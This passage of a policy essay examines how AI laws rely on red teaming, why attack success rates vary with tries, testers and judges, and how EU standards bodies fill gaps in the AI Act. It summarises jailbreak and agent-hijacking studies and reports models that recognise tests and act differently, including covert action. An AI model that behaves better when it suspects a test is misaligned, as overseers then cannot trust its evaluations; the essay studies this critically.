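None of these laws explains why it relies on red teaming, so the reasons have to be inferred from the circumstances and from what observers said at the time. The simplest explanation is that the practice already existed. Three months before Biden's order, seven large developers had promised to do it, and an industry group that included four of those developers published its own approach to red teaming in the same month as the order. A government that requires what companies already do can act quickly and meets little resistance. Ranjit Singh, a researcher at the non-profit Data & Society, told Axios that red teaming had an advantage over other methods because it was well established and easy for companies to focus on.

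The name also sounded rigorous. Axios called corporate red teaming a "tried-and-trusted" security method. But security experts had earned that trust by breaking into systems, and since the 1970s they had warned against drawing conclusions from failed attacks. A legislator who hears that experts attacked a model and found nothing may not know about that warning.

Red teaming also let lawmakers avoid agreeing on a threshold. IAPP makes the best case for doing without one. A generative model can produce endless outputs, and a small change in a prompt can change the answer, so a single score may mean little. Regulators can instead list the outcomes they fear most and have independent testers look for them. IAPP compares this with health care and autonomous vehicles, where regulators also use independent testing or audits in areas that require judgement.

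China's 2024 safety requirements for generative AI services, by contrast, set a numerical threshold. Developers must draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. It is easy to tell whether a developer has met that threshold, but a model with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 passes however dangerous those answers are, and the standard gives no evidence for choosing 90%. Unacceptable answers also include those that violate "core socialist values", so a good score may reflect political obedience more than safety.

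Someone still has to decide what counts as harm when the threshold is left out. Singh told Axios that red teams are helpful when the problem is clearly defined, but that policymakers and companies had yet to decide what models should be allowed to share. If two red teams got the same answer about a common poison, one might report a dangerous flaw while the other saw only information available in any library. Singh's colleague Brian Chen said the enthusiasm for red teaming had pushed aside other tools, such as assessments of how a system affects the people it is used on.

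A more favourable reading is that lawmakers kept the wording vague on purpose so that methods could improve. There is some evidence for this. Article 55 refers to the state of the art, which can change without a new vote, and Biden's order told the Commerce Department to update its technical criteria regularly. New York's hiring law shows the danger of fixing a method in law, since its formula uses the median even when an employer interviews only the top tenth. If the EU had written the best red-teaming method of 2023 into Article 55, developers might now have to use prompts designed for chatbots to test agents that operate computers for hours.

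Several governments have also delayed imposing duties while they learn how to test. Schwab and colleagues found that the UK, Japan, Canada and others set up institutes or testing programmes first and deferred obligations on developers. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models that companies choose to submit and cannot require the companies to change anything.

This reading is convincing where a law gives someone the job of supplying and revising the missing method. Biden's order gave that job to NIST, with a deadline, and the EU gave it to the drafters of the Code under the AI Office's supervision. The reading is weaker for California, where each developer writes its own method and can make it stricter or looser. The card industry's experience suggests that open wording alone does not improve a test. Visa left the method open in 2004, and merchants did not have to adopt one until the Council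 required it in 2015. Of the eleven jurisdictions in the survey that have a body to evaluate AI, only the EU has given that body the power to act on its findings.

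## What a red-team result can and cannot show

The laws on AI red teaming leave most of the test's design to the developer. Someone has to choose the attackers, their access to the model, the deadline and which answers count as harmful. Each choice can change the result, sometimes by more than the difference between two models.

Testers often summarise the outcome as an attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases that signal a refusal, or another AI model.

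### How one model can score 1% and 95%

Suppose that an attack works on 1% of single tries. If the tries are independent, the chance that it works at least once in 300 tries is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Two testers can correctly report very different success rates for the same model. One who tries each harmful request once will report about 1%, while one who makes 300 tries per request, and counts the request as a success if any of them works, will report about 95%.

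Researchers have published comparisons that mix success rates from a single attempt with success rates from many. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a study that reported an 89% success rate for a new way of getting past a chatbot's safeguards and 31% for an older one. The study gave the new method 392 attempts at each request and the older method one.

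They also reran the baseline from another study, in which a Llama 2 model had complied with 31% of harmful requests when asked once. When they repeated each request 50 times, with settings that made the answers more varied, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 elaborate methods in that study had scored 88%, so repetition may explain much of its apparent effectiveness. The comparison is approximate because the two teams used different judges.

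The 95% figure holds for a single request with the same chance of success on every try. An average over many requests can behave very differently, as *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains. All three of these invented models have a success rate of 1% on single tries across 100 requests:

| Chance of success on each try | Requests that succeed at least once in 300 tries |
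|---|---|
| 1% for every request | 95% |
| 10% for ten requests, zero for the rest | 10% |
| 100% for one request, zero for the rest | 1% |

Nobody can convert a one-try success rate into a many-try rate without the results for each request. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports trying to hijack an AI agent into carrying out five harmful tasks. The average success rate was 57% on one try and 80% after 25. If every attack had had a 57% chance of success on each try, the rate after 25 tries would have been almost 100%, so some attacks must have failed nearly every time.

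The average also counts every success equally, regardless of how serious it is. One of the five tasks was to send an innocuous email to a stranger, and another was to steal a user's files and demand a ransom.

### Testers, access and time

CAISI first attacked the agent, which ran on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with methods that other researchers had published. The strongest succeeded 11% of the time. Then its staff and red teamers from the UK's AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for this model, and the best of those succeeded 81% of the time. A developer that ran only the published attacks could truthfully have reported a maximum success rate of 11%.

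A red-team result depends as much on the testers' time as on their skill. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six early exercises. Members of the public and paid crowdworkers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, while two developers described six to seven months of testing before release. Testers who were short of time kept returning to the kinds of harm that were easy to produce, so the harder ones could go untested.

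A short red-team test can miss weaknesses that a longer one would find. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that testers at the AI Security Institute needed five hours to get past one model's safeguards on biological misuse, but ten minutes for other harmful content. A team with one hour would probably have reported that the biological safeguards held. Davies also reports that the time varied by developer, from roughly 30 minutes to five hours across their latest models.

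Testers with the same task and deadline still get different results. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed a ten-day competition with 217 active participants. About 98% completed the introductory challenge, but only 34% solved the last one. If a company had hired one of these participants at random, there would have been about a two-in-three chance that the tester reported its strongest defence unbroken.

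Automated testers are not necessarily more consistent. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 runs in which AI models attacked the same deliberately weak computer system. One model fully succeeded in 25% of its runs, and another in 85%. A single run with the weaker model would miss the full break-in three times out of four.

Testers' access to a model affects both what a red-team test measures and what it finds. Some expert testers receive a version without safeguards, so their results show what the model can do but not what a member of the public could get from it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggests testing the model with and without safeguards to see how much they contribute.

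Even the wording of the testers' instructions affects how often attacks succeed. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) had an AI attacker launch 22,500 attacks on five models under 45 sets of instructions adapted from real exercises. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they did not. Changing the type of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for changing the model under attack.

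The result for worked examples is less certain than the result for types of harm. The researchers assigned the types of harm themselves, but the worked examples came with the five original templates, which also differed in other ways.

### Who decides what is harmful

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed one from earlier work or left the decision to whichever automated judge they used.

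The researchers then gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 answers from two Llama models. For the newer model, one judge put the attack success rate at 1.9% and another at 7.7%, while a human annotator put it at 5.0%. The first judge rated the newer model safer than the older one and the second rated it less safe, although the human labels showed little difference between the models.

Some of this was error. The judge with the highest figure had flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. In other cases the judges differed on what counted as harm, such as whether a fake news story counts if nobody would believe it. The human labels came from one person, so they are a reference point but may be wrong.

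All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers (89%), but nearly all of those were answers they considered harmless. The 112 disputed answers included 39 of the 48 that the human annotator had counted as successful attacks.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests automated judges on difficult cases like these. People labelled 6,642 answers that one judge had flagged as harmful, and four other judges did only slightly better than chance at telling the harmful ones from the harmless. The sample leaves out easy refusals, so the judges would do better on a typical set of answers. But the flagged answers are the ones counted in an attack success rate.

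A small error rate can swamp the result when real successes are rare. If *r* is the true success rate, *d* the share of real successes that the judge catches and *f* the share of harmless answers that it wrongly counts, then

reported rate = *d* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *r*)

If the true success rate is 1%, a judge that meets the standard for fuel-tank tests, with 95% detection and 5% false alarms, will label 5.9% of attempts as successes (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99). More than four fifths of those reported successes will be false.

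Repeated tries make this worse. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its answers. After 300 independent tries at each request, the judge will have flagged at least one answer for 95% of the requests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* finds that attacks that rely on many tries benefit disproportionately from judges' mistakes.

Judges can agree closely on some tasks. In *ASPI* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, two AI judges agreed almost perfectly on which attacks had worked, more closely than three human raters did. It is probably easier to tell whether an agent carried out a forbidden action than whether a piece of writing is harmful.

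Using experts does not always help either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses about mental health. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The study attributes the low agreement to different views of what a good response is, which more training in the scoring system would not resolve. With agreement this low, a developer could change its result by choosing a different psychiatrist.

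Researchers often don't report how well their judges agree. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 gave no measure of agreement that corrects for chance. He proposes a minimum of 0.80 when scores decide whether a developer may release a system or has complied with the law. On a similar scale, the eight judges that Wan and colleagues tested ranged from 0.21 to 0.81 in their agreement with the human annotator.

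### Risks that the tests leave out

A red team can look thorough and still miss risks listed in a law. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compares 194,955 questions from public benchmarks with the risks in the EU's rules for general-purpose AI. None of the questions dealt with evading human oversight, self-replication or a model's ability to do AI research. All three are central to loss of human control, one of the risks in the EU's Code of Practice.

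The count covers public benchmarks as of 2025, and developers may have private tests for these abilities. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) sorts existing benchmarks under the Code's four categories of risk and reruns their questions with altered wording and in more realistic settings. The sorting should make gaps easier to see, but it doesn't add questions to a category that has none.

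Requests can also be in the right category but test the wrong thing. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that another study had used to test whether models break OpenAI's rules on political activity. Complying would clearly have broken the rules for only one of them. Seven were borderline and two were harmless, so complying with most of the ten is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

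### Models that recognise a test

AI models can often tell when someone is testing them. Larger models are better at this, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

Studies disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises evidence on both sides. In one study, researchers added or removed a model's reasoning about being tested, and the rate at which it acted covertly changed. In another, researchers made a similar change to openly available reasoning models and found small effects at most. The effect probably varies with the model and the behaviour, so a developer would have to measure it for each new model.

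*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model remarked too often that it was being tested. That was sensible, because if a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a clean result will make it look safer than it is. A successful attack is still informative, since the model misbehaved even though it may have known it was being tested.

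### Finding faults and certifying safety

Red teaming has a good record of finding faults. In all six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined in 2024, the testers found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes how Microsoft has used red teams to imitate real attacks on more than 100 of its AI products, testing whole systems as well as the models inside them.

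Most of the problems with attack success rates don't matter when red teaming is used to find flaws. A developer that sees its agent send a user's files to a stranger has something to fix, whether the attack took one try or 300. Chouldechova and colleagues explicitly exempt this kind of red teaming from their criticism because its purpose is to produce examples, not measurements.

Some evidence also suggests that developers act on what red teams find. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes a roughly 40-fold increase in the time the institute's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safeguards, from minutes for one model to several hours for a later generation. Davies attributes the increase to companies' investment in defences against particular kinds of misuse. Red teaming's contribution is hard to separate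 from the rest of that work, and the testers still got past the safeguards of every system they examined.

Red teaming has a much weaker record when people use it to certify that a model is safe. Feffer and colleagues warned in 2024 that presenting it as an answer to every risk "verges on security theater", which reassures people without protecting them. None of the six exercises had led a developer to withhold its model, and the developers often gave few details of their fixes. In *Red Teaming AI* (2024), Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli feared that red teaming would become a rubber stamp if companies set the targets, picked the testers and defined success themselves.

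In 2024, critics could point out that red-team exercises differed and that their purposes were vague. Experiments have since given these warnings a firmer basis. By late 2026, researchers had measured how much the results for the same model changed when they varied the attacks, the instructions or the judge. Feffer and colleagues conclude from their 2026 experiment that an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms that testers were not told to look for.

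*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally against certifying AI models by testing them. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h will also protect them at 30, because physics connects the two. No comparable theory connects a model's answer to one request with its answer to another. A model might refuse every dangerous request in a test because each one contains the word "help", and then comply with one that doesn't.

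A developer could estimate how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use from a random sample of real conversations, without a theory of why it misbehaves, much as pollsters can estimate how a country will vote without a theory of each voter. But attackers look for requests that work instead of choosing them at random, and a sample of ordinary conversations may contain none of those requests.

### Claims with limits

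A clean red-team result supports a narrow claim about what a particular team could find with particular access in a fixed amount of time. In simple cases, this claim can be quantified. If 300 independent tries of one attack on one request all fail, the true success rate is probably below 1%, since a rate of 1% would produce 300 straight failures only about 5% of the time.

When an attack fails all 300 of a tester's tries, the result is useful but narrow. An attack that works 0.5% of the time has a 22% chance of failing all 300 tries, and an attacker who makes 300 more has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. To rule out a success rate of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence, the tester would need about 30,000 tries. However many tries the tester makes, the result applies only to that attack. CAISI's agent, for example, looked fairly secure until someone wrote a better attack.

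Red-team results can support a broader claim when they estimate what an attack would cost. The research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its testers found no general way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000. The estimates for the four models differed by a factor of more than a hundred.

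Because FAR.AI tested the models in the same way, its result is better evidence for comparing them than four success rates from four developers would be. Readers can also compare the dollar figure with what a particular attacker could spend. A $14,000 obstacle would stop most people who act on impulse, but not a government or a well-funded criminal group. The estimate covers only the attacks that FAR.AI knew about in July 2026, and a cheaper attack would make it out of date even if the models stayed the same.

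## Standards bodies: who fills in what the law leaves open

Laws on AI red teaming leave the design of the test to developers. For AI systems the EU classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants, lawmakers left many similar choices to standards bodies, which are mostly private organisations whose members agree on technical rules.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" but sets no figure for any of them. It also directs the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness, so the legislators evidently knew some of the measurements did not exist yet.

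### From a goal to a standard

The EU has made product law this way since 1985. Legislation sets out essential requirements, and harmonised standards supply the technical detail. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission describes the procedure:

1. The Commission asks one or more of the three recognised European standards organisations to write standards. For AI it asked two of them, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law.
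2. A committee writes the drafts. CEN and CENELEC had set up theirs, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), in 2021. Seven Commission officials follow its work and advise on the law, but they have no vote and do not draft.
3. National standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR, open each draft to public comment and then vote on it.
4. The Commission compares the finished standard with the law. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
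5. A company that follows a cited standard gains a presumption of conformity with the requirements that the standard covers.

The presumption matters a great deal for AI because the providers of most high-risk systems assess their own compliance. A firm that sells hiring software can check its own product against the standard, and no outsider has to confirm the result before the software goes on sale.

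For the fourth step, the Commission uses a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The checklist calls for reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, both of which concern reliability. It also calls for tests appropriate for showing compliance, which is closer to validity. But in describing the checklist, the Commission does not mention any need for evidence that systems that pass the tests work better in use.

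### Deadlines that kept moving

CEN and CENELEC had until April 2025 to deliver the AI standards. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their structure, their scope and the level of detail in their technical requirements. The Commission issued a new request later that year, and a timeline from the Council of the EU gives the new deadline as August 2026. The high-risk duties were due to begin that month, so companies would have had almost no time to apply the standards even if the committee had finished on time.

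In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted an exceptional measure to save time. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that received a positive response from the public enquiry could skip the formal vote, and the committee would deal with any comments in the next version. A test could therefore be published with a flaw that a commenter had already found, and the Commission would have to catch it in its own review.

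The EU then postponed the high-risk duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of those duties were due to start.

| | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| CEN and CENELEC deliver the standards | April 2025 | August 2026 |
| Duties begin for uses such as hiring and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
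| Duties begin for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The omnibus gives two main reasons for the delay: standards and other guidance were late, and so were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. Companies had a reasonable complaint, since few could have guessed what level of robustness would count as "appropriate". But harmonised standards are formally optional. If companies could realistically have complied without them, late standards would have been a much weaker reason to postpone the law.

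The delay will also have effects after 2027, because a type of system that is already on the market when the duties begin can generally stay on sale without meeting them, as long as its design does not change significantly. Providers of hiring software therefore have another sixteen months to launch products that the rules may never cover.

The first standard written to support the Act, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. It sets requirements for a provider's quality management system, meaning its procedures for developing, documenting and maintaining AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. But according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a standard brings the presumption of conformity only once the Commission has cited it. A June catalogue entry, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), marks EN 18286 as "Not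 Harmonized", and the Commission does not appear to have cited it by early December.

Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, a government website on standards and quality, lists 18 published JTC 21 standards and 35 under development. The main published ones include technical reports on data quality and environmental sustainability, and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists. When CEN and CENELEC announced EN 18286, they had not yet published their standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging.

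### Procedures in place of measurements

Harmonised standards used to deal mainly with health and safety. A committee that writes a standard for toys can set fire to the materials and time how fast they burn. The AI Act is the first EU law to use such standards for fundamental rights, according to two researchers quoted in *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. A committee writing standards for the Act has to address questions such as how much bias a system may show and when a dataset represents the population well enough.

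Committees without an accepted way to measure something can still agree on a procedure, such as requiring a provider to look for bias, record what it finds and name the person responsible. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to concentrate on process, which "tends to make enforcement of an outcome harder". Kris Shrishak, a researcher who took part in the standards work for a civil liberties group, said a company could complete every required step for detecting and correcting bias and still sell a system that does harm.

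Suppose a standard requires providers to choose their own measure of accuracy, set their own target, test against it and document the result. Of 1,000 applicants for a job, 100 would do it well. A tool that rejects everyone is right about the other 900, so it is 90% accurate. A second tool selects 80 of the 100 good applicants and 120 of the other 900. It is right about the 80 it selects and the 780 it correctly rejects, so it is 86% accurate. A provider that chose the share of correct decisions as its measure and 88% as its target could pass the useless tool, fail the useful one and document both results as the standard requires.

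A better procedure would require the provider to justify its choice of measure, and a competent reviewer would reject this measure. But the requirement would then depend on the reviewer's judgement, and the provider is the first reviewer for most high-risk systems.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The best-known procedural standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, published in December 2023. An organisation that follows it adopts an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, keeps records, audits itself and corrects problems. An outside auditor can then certify that the organisation has such a management system and uses it, without having to test any models.

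Suppose a certified company sells a hiring tool that gives one group of applicants three times as many interviews as another. The auditor would look for a procedure for reviewing bias, a record of the review, and the name of the manager who approved the release. If the company had followed its procedure and judged the gap acceptable, it could keep its certificate, even though a test of the tool at the employer's actual cutoff would reveal the gap.

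Management certificates have one advantage over tests, which is that a management system covers how the company handles each new version of a model, while a test result describes a single version that the developer may replace within months. A company that cannot say who approves its releases probably doesn't test them well either. The certificate is reasonable evidence about an organisation's habits, but it is misleading when customers take it as evidence that the product is fair or safe.

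American technology companies pushed for the EU to use ISO/IEC 42001 for the quality management system that Article 17 of the AI Act requires, according to an expert who spoke anonymously to Corporate Europe Observatory. The European Commission judged the standard unsuitable, partly because it defines risk as risk to the organisation, while the AI Act defines it as risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The same expert said the ISO definition would have let companies balance harm to people's rights against profit.

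The dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year. JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through the international text line by line and depart from it where the Act required. EN 18286 still describes how a provider should organise itself, as Article 17 requires, so it can't be used to decide what level of accuracy is appropriate under Article 15.

### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct restricts what participants can reveal about who else took part. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn and other public pages and found 143 people who appeared to be involved. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. The list is incomplete, since the Commission put the number of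 experts at more than 200, and it relies mostly on what people wrote about themselves.

The European Commission's position on these figures has changed. In January 2025 it acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that most participants still came from industry. In its 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, it cited a survey that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness began in March 2025. In that survey, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

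Both counts could describe the same committee if they classify consultants differently. Corporate employees make up 38% of Corporate Europe Observatory's list, and counting consultants brings industry's share above half. If consultants described themselves as independents in the survey, it would show no industry majority. The survey results are on an internal platform, so outsiders can't check how many experts answered or how the survey categorized them. Consultants also do not have to declare publicly who pays them.

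CEN and CENELEC sent their own reply, which the Commission attached, but it gives no breakdown of the membership. They point out that anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, and that they have done more than usual to inform people about the AI work, with a website and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers. They also confirm that working documents should stay within the bodies that cooperate on the standards.

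A headcount is a poor measure of influence. An official on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work, but "people who actually write the standards, it is maximum five". National delegations hold the votes, and a multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch. One expert recalled hearing similar opinions from people from seven countries, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three delegations, although a head of delegation must present the position agreed by the national committee.

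Four organisations receive EU money to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment, but they cannot vote. They still have some influence. The small-business group leads the working group for the risk management and quality management standards, and the trade unions' confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. The confederation receives about €366,000 a year from the EU for all its work on standards.

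The Commission argues that industry has to be central because the work needs technical expertise and companies are the main users of the standards. It rejects applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to standards work, since they would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. That is a fair reason to let these people take part, but it does not explain why the public should not know who employs them.

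### What the courts decided

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice make this secrecy harder to defend. The first, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), began when a builder sued a supplier over crushed stone that had damaged a building in Dublin. The Court held that a harmonised standard, such as the European one for crushed stone, is part of EU law because of its legal effects, even though a private body wrote it, and that the Commission must monitor how the standards bodies work. It also held that the standard did not dictate how the Irish court should establish whether the stone met the contract, so a judge in such a dispute can consider evidence other than the standard's own test.

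In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profits had asked the Commission for copies of toy safety standards, which standards bodies normally sell. The Court ruled that an overriding public interest justifies disclosing harmonised standards, because people should have free access to the law. Disclosure also helps outside researchers, who can't assess a test's validity without reading how it works.

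The European Commission argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites it, so the ruling gives the public no right to see drafts, agendas or minutes. The European Ombudsman's April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, describes the question as open, because the Court took no position on documents about the drafting process.

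The inquiry ended in November. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, according to her office's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She also suggested ways for the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open.

Committee minutes would help anyone who later has to judge a test. Without one committee member's account, few people would know that the 80% threshold in American hiring law was a compromise. If JTC 21 also sets a threshold by compromise, readers of the finished standard may think it was based on evidence.

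### Voluntary guidance in the United States

The United States has no equivalent procedure for AI. NIST, the standards institute within the Commerce Department, writes voluntary guidance, and other bodies then attach consequences to it. The payment card industry's rules on penetration testing, for example, cite a NIST guide. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, offered a defence to companies that found and fixed a violation and otherwise followed NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 has a similar defence.

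NIST published the framework in 2023. El Filali and Bedar (2026) note in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that it calls for documented test sets, metrics and tools but avoids specifying how much evaluation is enough. They see the same approach in the EU's rules and attribute it to how quickly evaluation methods change.

NIST's framework lists the lack of consensus on robust and verifiable ways to measure risk and trustworthiness as a challenge in managing AI risk. It also warns that measurements can be oversimplified or gamed, that people may come to rely on them in unexpected ways, and that laboratory results may differ from what happens in real use.

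Those warnings suit a voluntary document, whose readers can take the advice that fits their case. They have less effect once a legislature makes following the document a legal defence, because a company's lawyer then has to show only that the company followed it. A company could document every test the framework calls for and gain protection from liability based on measurements that NIST considers immature.

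Laws that refer to the latest version of the framework also let a federal agency change a legal defence in state law. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework.

### Expertise and speed

Supporters of standards argue that committees have technical knowledge that legislatures lack. For much of the work, this is true. Few members of parliament would know how to keep test data separate from training data, or how many repeated runs a robustness test needs. Even Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation, a critic of the AI standards process, told Corporate Europe Observatory that leaving technical details to standards has some advantage, because the regulations would otherwise be even more complex.

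Expertise is less helpful for deciding how much harm to accept. An engineer can estimate how often a system wrongly rejects disabled applicants, but has no special authority to say that 3% is acceptable and 6% is not. For fuel tanks, the EPA set the required performance and vendors chose the method. The AI Act gives JTC 21 part of the job of setting required performance and part of the job of choosing methods. The committee can write procedures without setting limits, which leaves each provider to set its own limits.

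For AI, the EU has so far found it easier to change the statute than to finish the standards, although the other common argument is that standards are easier to amend than statutes. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that European standards take six years on average, and that the Commission wants to cut this to four. Parliament and the member states passed the digital omnibus about eight months after the Commission proposed it. The comparison is a little unfair to standards, because revising one should be quicker than writing one, and lawmakers had an urgent deadline. JTC 21 also plans to start on new versions as soon as it publishes the first ones.

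The EU can intervene if a standard turns out to be weak. The Commission can write its own "common specifications" when standards are missing or inadequate, although it told the Ombudsman in February that it had no plans to do so at that stage. After it cites a standard, a member state or the European Parliament can object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. Until it does, companies that follow the weak standard keep their presumption of conformity.

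## Firms that sell testing, and their part in writing the rules

Many of the people who write Europe's AI standards work for companies that will have to follow them. Those companies generally want required tests to be cheap. Testing firms, by contrast, gain when a rule makes customers buy a test every year, and gain more if only approved firms may do the work. Firms that sell products that help others pass a test can also have a stake, as with the makers of flame retardants who lobbied over furniture fire tests.

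Suppose a law makes 1,000 companies commission a penetration test every year. A careful test takes ten days and costs $20,000, while a hasty one takes two days and costs $4,000. The law then guarantees testers between $4 million and $20 million a year in total. But if either report satisfies the law, a company that only wants to comply will save $16,000 by hiring a hasty tester instead of a careful one.

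An accreditation rule could change this if it required testers to show how many planted flaws they can find, since hasty firms would then have to improve or leave the market. A rule that required only an exam and a fee would keep out newcomers and raise prices, while a two-day test would still be legal. Established testers might favour either rule, so their support is weak evidence that a rule is good.

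It is usually easy to show that a seller benefited from a rule, but much harder to show that the seller shaped it, because that requires drafts, minutes or an account from someone who was there.

### Card security

Visa's 2004 standard created a closed market by allowing only approved vendors to scan a merchant's network from outside. Under the PCI Security Standards Council's 2015 guidance, a merchant's own qualified staff may scan the network from inside and carry out the penetration test. Entry is therefore restricted only for external scanning, the most automated of the three services.

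The rule gave approved vendors guaranteed customers, but it is only an inference that the vendors asked for it. A good alternative explanation is that the card companies had their own reasons for wanting scanners they had vetted, since a scan has a pass mark and they had to rely on results from merchants they could not inspect themselves.

The authorship of the 2015 guidance is better documented. Its title page names a special interest group as the author, and its acknowledgements list the group's 128 member organisations. These include security firms that sell testing or compliance services, such as Trustwave, Coalfire and Rapid7, and customers such as Tesco, British Airways and Domino's Pizza. The list does not separate sellers from buyers or show who drafted which passage.

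Some of the guidance suits firms that sell testing, such as its advice to look at testers' certifications and experience and its coverage of repeat tests after repairs. Other parts would reduce those firms' income. The guidance's preferred approach is to tell testers about the system in advance, which reduces the hours they can bill. In its example of a clothing company with six identically configured stores, the tester examines the internal networks of only two and assumes that any weakness found there exists in all six.

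Sellers therefore helped write the guidance, but the text does not look like their work alone. Their involvement may well have improved it, because a supermarket's compliance manager might not know that a scan and a penetration test find different things, and the testers had good reason to explain the difference.

In 2016 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered nine firms that assess compliance with the card standard, a business related to testing, to explain how they work, including how assessors and clients interact and what other services the firms sell. Three of the nine, GuidePoint Security, SecurityMetrics and Sword & Shield, had belonged to the group that produced the guidance. The Commission does not appear to have published what it learned, so the best official attempt to examine the conflict of interest in card security produced no public evidence either way.

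### New York's hiring law

In New York City, makers of hiring software had the clearest role among the sellers. Matt O'Brien reported for the Associated Press in November 2021 that pymetrics, a New York company whose software assessed applicants through online games, had lobbied for the bias-audit bill. He noted that the bill favoured companies that, like pymetrics, already published fairness audits. HireVue, which sells video interview software, also welcomed the legislation.

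Pymetrics had paid for an audit by researchers at Northeastern University, who described it in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson and colleagues, 2021). Among other things, they checked whether the company's software took the steps pymetrics said it took to satisfy the four-fifths rule. A law requiring companies to publish something similar would have cost pymetrics little, and less than it would have cost competitors that were less prepared.

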